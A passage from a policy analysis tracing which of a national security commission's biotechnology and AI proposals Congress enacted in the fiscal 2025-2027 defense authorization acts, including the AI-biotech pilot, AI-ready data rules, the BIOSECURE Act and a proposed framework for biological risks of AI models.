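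AGORA's *H.R. 9626, DOD Secure Computing and Data Storage Plan Development*, an entry in a public archive of AI laws, gives the text of a separate House bill that describes the same plan in detail. Where feasible, DoD would build the system from computers it already had. The Under Secretary would choose projects that DoD was already funding and that had shown early success. The bill's examples were medical countermeasures, new materials for military use, and domestic biomanufacturing to replace parts of the supply chain.

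Congress dropped the plan and returned to something much closer to the staff's suggestion. Section 236 of the fiscal 2025 act, which became law on December 23, 2024, requires the Secretary of Defense to carry out a pilot program through one or more public-private partnerships. The section's full title, given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 236* (2024), nearly copies the white paper's wording, including the odd phrase "toward biotechnology". This is good evidence that the provision came from the commission.

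| Stage | What DoD would do | Secure computing |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, January 2024 | Could set up a partnership to develop and demonstrate near-term uses | Not mentioned |
| House versions, 2024 | Must write a plan within a year | The main purpose of the plan |
| Section 236, December 2024 | Must run a five-year pilot through partnerships | May offer its computers and data storage to partners, who would pay for them |

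The final version is stronger than the House plan because it requires DoD to run a program, not just describe one, but it is weaker in most other ways. Congress named no official below the Secretary to run the pilot, gave no criteria for choosing projects, and authorized no specific sum. DoD may let partners use its laboratories and computers, but only "on a reimbursable basis", which a large company can afford more easily than a university group.

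DoD had to start the pilot within a year of the law's enactment, by December 23, 2025, and must end it five years after it starts. The first report to Congress was due on the same day as the start deadline, so DoD could have met both deadlines by reporting on a pilot that had barely begun. Later reports are due every second December, although they are labeled annual in the law's heading. A year before the pilot ends, DoD must send Congress a plan for making it permanent, including the yearly cost.

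DoD's reports must cover the biological data it already holds, cybersecurity, intellectual property agreements, the uses it has found for AI, and whether any of the technology is ready for military use. They do not have to cover whether the models could help someone make a weapon. That seems a missed opportunity, because a program in which DoD laboratories check biological models' predictions could also measure how often dangerous designs would work.

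### AI-ready data from DoD research

In recommendation 4.1b, the commission asked for a government-wide standard for AI-ready biological data. Congress has so far enacted a version only for DoD, in section 245 of the fiscal 2026 act. The President signed that act on December 18, 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025).

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 245* gives the details. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Defense must put requirements in place so that researchers collect and store certain biological data in a form that AI can use. DoD decides which datasets qualify, based on factors such as their type, size and sensitivity and how much federal money paid for them. Its requirements must include:

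- guidance on metadata and on measures of data quality, including how complete the data are and how easily others can combine them
- several levels of cybersecurity and access control
- exceptions, including for data that may affect national security
- protection for people's privacy

DoD must consult the researchers it funds in universities, companies and the military so that the requirements don't become too burdensome.

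Section 245 improves on the commission's plan in one respect, because it covers research under any form of funding, including contracts and university grants.

The section covers only research that DoD has "entirely funded". Suppose DoD pays a university laboratory to measure 20,000 variants of an enzyme, and a National Institutes of Health grant pays one of the scientists. Read literally, the section would not apply to that dataset. Scientists often combine money from several sources, so the word "entirely" could exclude a large share of DoD's university research.

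Section 245 is also about how researchers store data, and doesn't require DoD to share them. Congress left out the commission's conditions on raw data, experimental controls and retrieval within a year, though DoD could add them. Congress also didn't specify who must keep the data after a project ends. Under Section 245, the data from the two DARPA programs that the commission complained about would have been better organized, but might still have been lost.

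The access levels are the closest thing in either act to a safeguard on AI training data. DoD could use them to restrict access to measurements of what makes a virus more dangerous, much as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for all such research, but Congress left that choice to the department.

### An office, a strategy and ethical guidelines

The fiscal 2026 act also creates a Biotechnology Management Office in DoD. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed the office, and Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (July 2025) found no direct counterpart in the House bill. Under the Senate text, a senior official with relevant experience would run the office, write a biotechnology strategy and coordinate DoD's work in the field. *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, traces DoD's biotechnology provisions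 to the commission's final report.

This office is a smaller version of the coordination office that the commission wanted in the White House, but it may work better. According to Giordano, it reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who can settle a dispute between the Army and the Navy. A White House coordinator would have to persuade agencies with separate budgets and overseers in Congress.

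Section 246 requires the strategy. House drafters had proposed a similar biotechnology "roadmap" in 2024, which DoD would have updated at least every two years. AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a guide for American research universities, describes a report to Congress on the security implications of biotechnology and ways to improve DoD's approach. The commission had also asked for a $5 billion "grand challenge" research competition, but the section only requires DoD to assess whether one would be worthwhile.

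Other proposals seem to have shrunk in the same way. The House wanted a separate study of biotechnology in wargames, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology*. It also voted to make DoD train its staff in biotechnology, according to DefenseScoop's *As China advances, Congress wants DOD to get up to speed*. In Giordano's account of the final act, wargaming and training are both topics for the strategy. A good strategy could lead to both the study and the training, but DoD could also address training in the strategy without providing any.

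Congress did more for manufacturing. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* reports that the act writes existing biomanufacturing programs into law and requires DoD to accommodate products made with biology in its specifications. The second change is cheap and could matter a lot. If the specification for a lubricant names a petroleum ingredient, a company that makes an equally good lubricant with microbes can't sell it to the military.

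The Senate committee wanted guidelines for the "ethical and responsible development and deployment of biotechnology", and Giordano lists ethical guidance among the act's main subjects. Such guidelines would largely meet the commission's request for a set of principles. They will be hardest to write for uses that change soldiers' bodies. Giordano, who works at DoD's own National Defense University, thinks that existing treaties and policies don't deal adequately with what biotechnology can already do. He wants commanders to have formal advisory bodies on what is permissible. Advisers can help with cases that written guidelines didn't foresee, though advisers inside the chain of command may find it hard to say no.

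### Chinese suppliers and the BIOSECURE Act

In recommendation 2.5b, the commission asked Congress to stop companies that work with national security agencies or the Department of Health and Human Services from using certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. The BIOSECURE Act, section 851 of the fiscal 2026 act, covers more of the government. McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains that the act bars federal agencies and recipients of federal grants and loans from using equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern".

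A company can get that label by being on the 1260H list, DoD's list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, or by being added through a new national security review led by OMB. Earlier versions of the bill named WuXi AppTec, the manufacturer that the commission thinks American drug companies depend on too much. The final text names no companies, so the effect on the industry will depend mostly on OMB's list.

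OMB has until December 18, 2026, to publish the first list. The ban will take effect later, after the government has rewritten its purchasing rules. Even then, a company that has no federal contract, grant or loan can keep using a listed supplier.

The commission's support probably helped get the BIOSECURE proposal into the fiscal 2026 act, but the commission deserves only part of the credit. Members of Congress introduced the first BIOSECURE bills more than a year before the commission's final report came out, and left the proposal out of the fiscal 2025 act. Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Act Included in Final Draft NDAA Compromise Text* (2025) mentions weeks of further negotiation before the proposal entered the fiscal 2026 act.

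### How the proposals fared

The table covers the commission's main proposals on AI and those that most affect defense. A proposal counts as "in part" if the commission wanted it for the whole government but Congress enacted a version for DoD alone.

| Proposal | Provision | Enacted? |
|---|---|---|
| AI and biotechnology sandbox (white paper) | Fiscal 2025, section 236 | Whole, but with no money of its own |
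| Limits on Chinese suppliers (2.5b) | Fiscal 2026, BIOSECURE Act | Whole, and for more agencies |
| Ethical principles for DoD (chapter 3) | Fiscal 2026, ethical guidelines | Mostly |
| Standard for AI-ready data (4.1b) | Fiscal 2026, section 245 | In part, for DoD only |
| Senior biotechnology officials in each agency (1.2a) | Fiscal 2026, officials in defense and intelligence | In part |
| Plants for products DoD needs (3.2a) | Fiscal 2026, biomanufacturing programs | In part |
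| Research challenge on engineering biology (4.3b) | Fiscal 2026, section 246, assessment of a possible competition | In small part |
| White House coordination office (1.1a) | None, but DoD has its own office | No |
| Web of Biological Data (4.1a) | None | No |
| Cloud labs (4.1d) | Pilot in the House bill for fiscal 2027 | Not yet |
| Independent group to assess AI models (white paper) | Related framework in the Senate bill for fiscal 2027 | Not yet |
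| Enforcement of gene synthesis screening (4.4a) | None | No |

### The fiscal 2027 bills

The fiscal 2027 defense bill has met more opposition in Congress than the fiscal 2026 bill did. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026, after voting down an earlier set of rules for the debate. House leaders also attached a disputed bill on voter eligibility. In the Senate, a motion to take up the committee's bill failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed. The committee had approved that bill 18 to 9. In 2025 it had approved the fiscal 2026 bill 26 to 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

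The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). They seem not to have agreed on a text as of December 5. That isn't unusually late, since Congress released the compromise text of the previous act on December 7, 2025, and the President signed it eleven days later.

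The House and Senate armed services committees have taken up different parts of the commission's program. NSCEB lists the House provisions in *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) and the Senate provisions in *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026).

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Automated laboratories | Pilot program for cloud labs, at least one of them for biotechnology | None listed |
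| Research by competition | Prizes for developing and commercializing biotechnology (section 221) | None listed |
| Manufacturing | Permission to test biomanufacturing near the front (section 223); access to the Industrial Base Fund (section 1822) | Request for a review of specifications that may disadvantage biological products |
| Chinese access and supply chains | Yearly reports on critical dependencies in biotechnology that DoD buys or funds | Ban on some DoD partners giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern (section 882) |
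| Biological risks of AI models | None listed | Framework for evaluating and reducing the risks, and a ban on buying models that don't meet it (section 1654) |

The House provisions would give the commission more of what it asked for. A cloud lab pilot in DoD could test the commission's plan for a national network before the National Science Foundation builds one. The House committee would also set up pilots to monitor military bases for pathogens, both in wastewater and with a system that isn't limited to pathogens chosen in advance. Such a system might detect an engineered virus that a test for known diseases would miss.

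Section 1654 matters more for AI safety, and it goes further than anything in the commission's final report. DoD would write the framework and could not buy a model inconsistent with it. Several leading AI companies want DoD's business, so the ban could influence how they test and protect models they also sell to other customers. Unlike the risk group in the white paper, DoD could get developers to respond to its findings because they would otherwise lose a sale.

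The effect would depend on whether DoD wrote the framework to require serious testing or to accept a developer's description of its own safeguards. Many biological design tools are free, so DoD scientists could still download them despite a ban on buying, unless DoD extended the framework to free software. Developers with no interest in military contracts would not lose any sales they wanted.

Negotiators could still drop Section 1654, since the commission lists no matching provision in the House committee's bill. In 2025, the provision for the Biotechnology Management Office also started only in the Senate bill, and it became law.

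### Why Congress passed some proposals and not others

Proposals that Congress could limit to DoD were the most successful. The House and Senate did not set up a conference committee in 2025, and Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* notes that leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final text themselves. They could agree on a new DoD office without asking anyone else. Other committees oversee the Interior Department and NIST, and their leaders usually expect a say in proposals that give those agencies work.

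This explains why the DoD version of an idea often did better than the civilian version. DoD has a data requirement, while the civilian counterpart, the *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*, which would have NIST write the standard, remains a separate bill. DoD also has a biotechnology office, which the White House lacks. The 13 biotechnology amendments that NSCEB lists for the fiscal 2027 House bill fit this pattern. All concern civilian agencies or private companies, including the plan to sequence organisms on public lands and support for teaching biotechnology in high schools. Their sponsors had to ask for a vote on the House floor because the committee had not included them in its bill.

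The sponsors may have tried to reduce this problem by naming fewer agencies. When Representative Bice offered the National Biotechnology Initiative as an amendment in September 2025, the text published by the House Rules Committee named 13 participating agencies, including the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the US Trade Representative. Her June 2026 version named eight. A shorter list gives fewer committees a reason to object, but it also makes the coordinating body less useful.

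Neither cost nor seats on the commission explain very well which proposals were enacted. Most of the enacted provisions are cheap, but the White House office would also be cheap and still hasn't passed. Khanna's place on the House subcommittee must have helped the AI sandbox. But neither of the commission's two senators, Young and Padilla, sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which proposed the Biotechnology Management Office and section 1654.

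The BIOSECURE Act is the clearest exception to the rule about committees. It binds civilian agencies and gives the leading role to OMB, yet Congress passed it in a defense act. It had some advantages over the commission's other civilian proposals, because it creates no new agency, needs little federal money, and restricts Chinese companies, which has broad support in both parties. Even so, it entered a defense act only on a later attempt. The need for other committees' consent is probably an obstacle that a popular proposal can overcome.

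Gene synthesis screening did not enter the acts, even though Tom Cotton, a sponsor of the pending Senate bill on it, sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The armed services committees could have required screening of DNA that DoD pays for, which is within their jurisdiction. The executive branch's November 2026 policy will require this for DoD's life sciences grants, though less permanently than a law would.

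On AI safety, the commission dropped its staff's proposal for an independent risk group before the final report, so the committees that wrote the fiscal 2026 act had no formal recommendation on testing AI models to consider. The Senate committee took up the subject a year later anyway. The commission might have got something similar into law sooner if it had kept the staff's idea and written a version for DoD.

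### What DoD has done so far

It is too early to judge most of this because the main deadlines in the fiscal 2026 act have not passed. DoD's requirements for AI-ready data and OMB's list of Chinese companies are both due on December 18, 2026. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1069* requires a wider review of DoD's biodefense policies and programs by December 31. The commission may have had no influence on that provision, but the review would be a natural place for DoD to explain what it thinks AI adds to the biological threat.

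The AI pilot is the exception. Its first report to Congress was due almost a year ago, and DoD should have started work by then, but it is unclear whether DoD did either. The timing was bad for a new program with no money of its own. In fiscal 2025, DoD operated under a full-year continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Such a resolution mostly extends the previous year's spending, which makes it harder to start anything new.

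There are some signs of activity elsewhere. NSCEB reports that DoD now treats biotechnology as a core technology on a par with AI and quantum computing. In its June 2026 report, the Senate committee told DoD's Office of Net Assessment to work with the Biotechnology Management Office on a briefing about American competitiveness in biotechnology. The senators evidently expected the new management office to be working by then, but that doesn't show how many people it has or what it has decided.

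DoD has also kept funding biotechnology through its older programs. In 2026 DARPA launched a program to develop a shelf-stable blood substitute, and Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Urged to Mass-Produce Synthetic Blood for War Injuries* reports that the agency hopes to have an authorized product as early as fiscal 2029. Both armed services committees took an interest in the project. Chapter 3 was meant to encourage practical products like this, but DARPA was already funding such research, so the program doesn't show much about whether the new laws have changed anything.

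The sums Congress has discussed are small. In its fiscal 2026 bill, the Senate committee added $25 million for biotechnology research and data, and $137 million for a Navy laboratory that works on synthetic biology. Both sums were only authorizations. For fiscal 2027, Senate appropriators recommended about $1.07 trillion for DoD, so $25 million would be roughly 0.002 percent of that amount. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that, as of November 23, Congress had still not settled the fiscal 2027 appropriations.

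Outside checks are only beginning. The Senate committee has asked the Comptroller General, head of the Government Accountability Office, to examine whether military specifications put biological products at a disadvantage. That would test one of the more practical changes in the fiscal 2026 act. A similar review of the AI pilot would be more useful for the commission's work on AI, because it could establish which partners DoD chose, what they paid for laboratory time, and whether any model's predictions proved accurate when tested.
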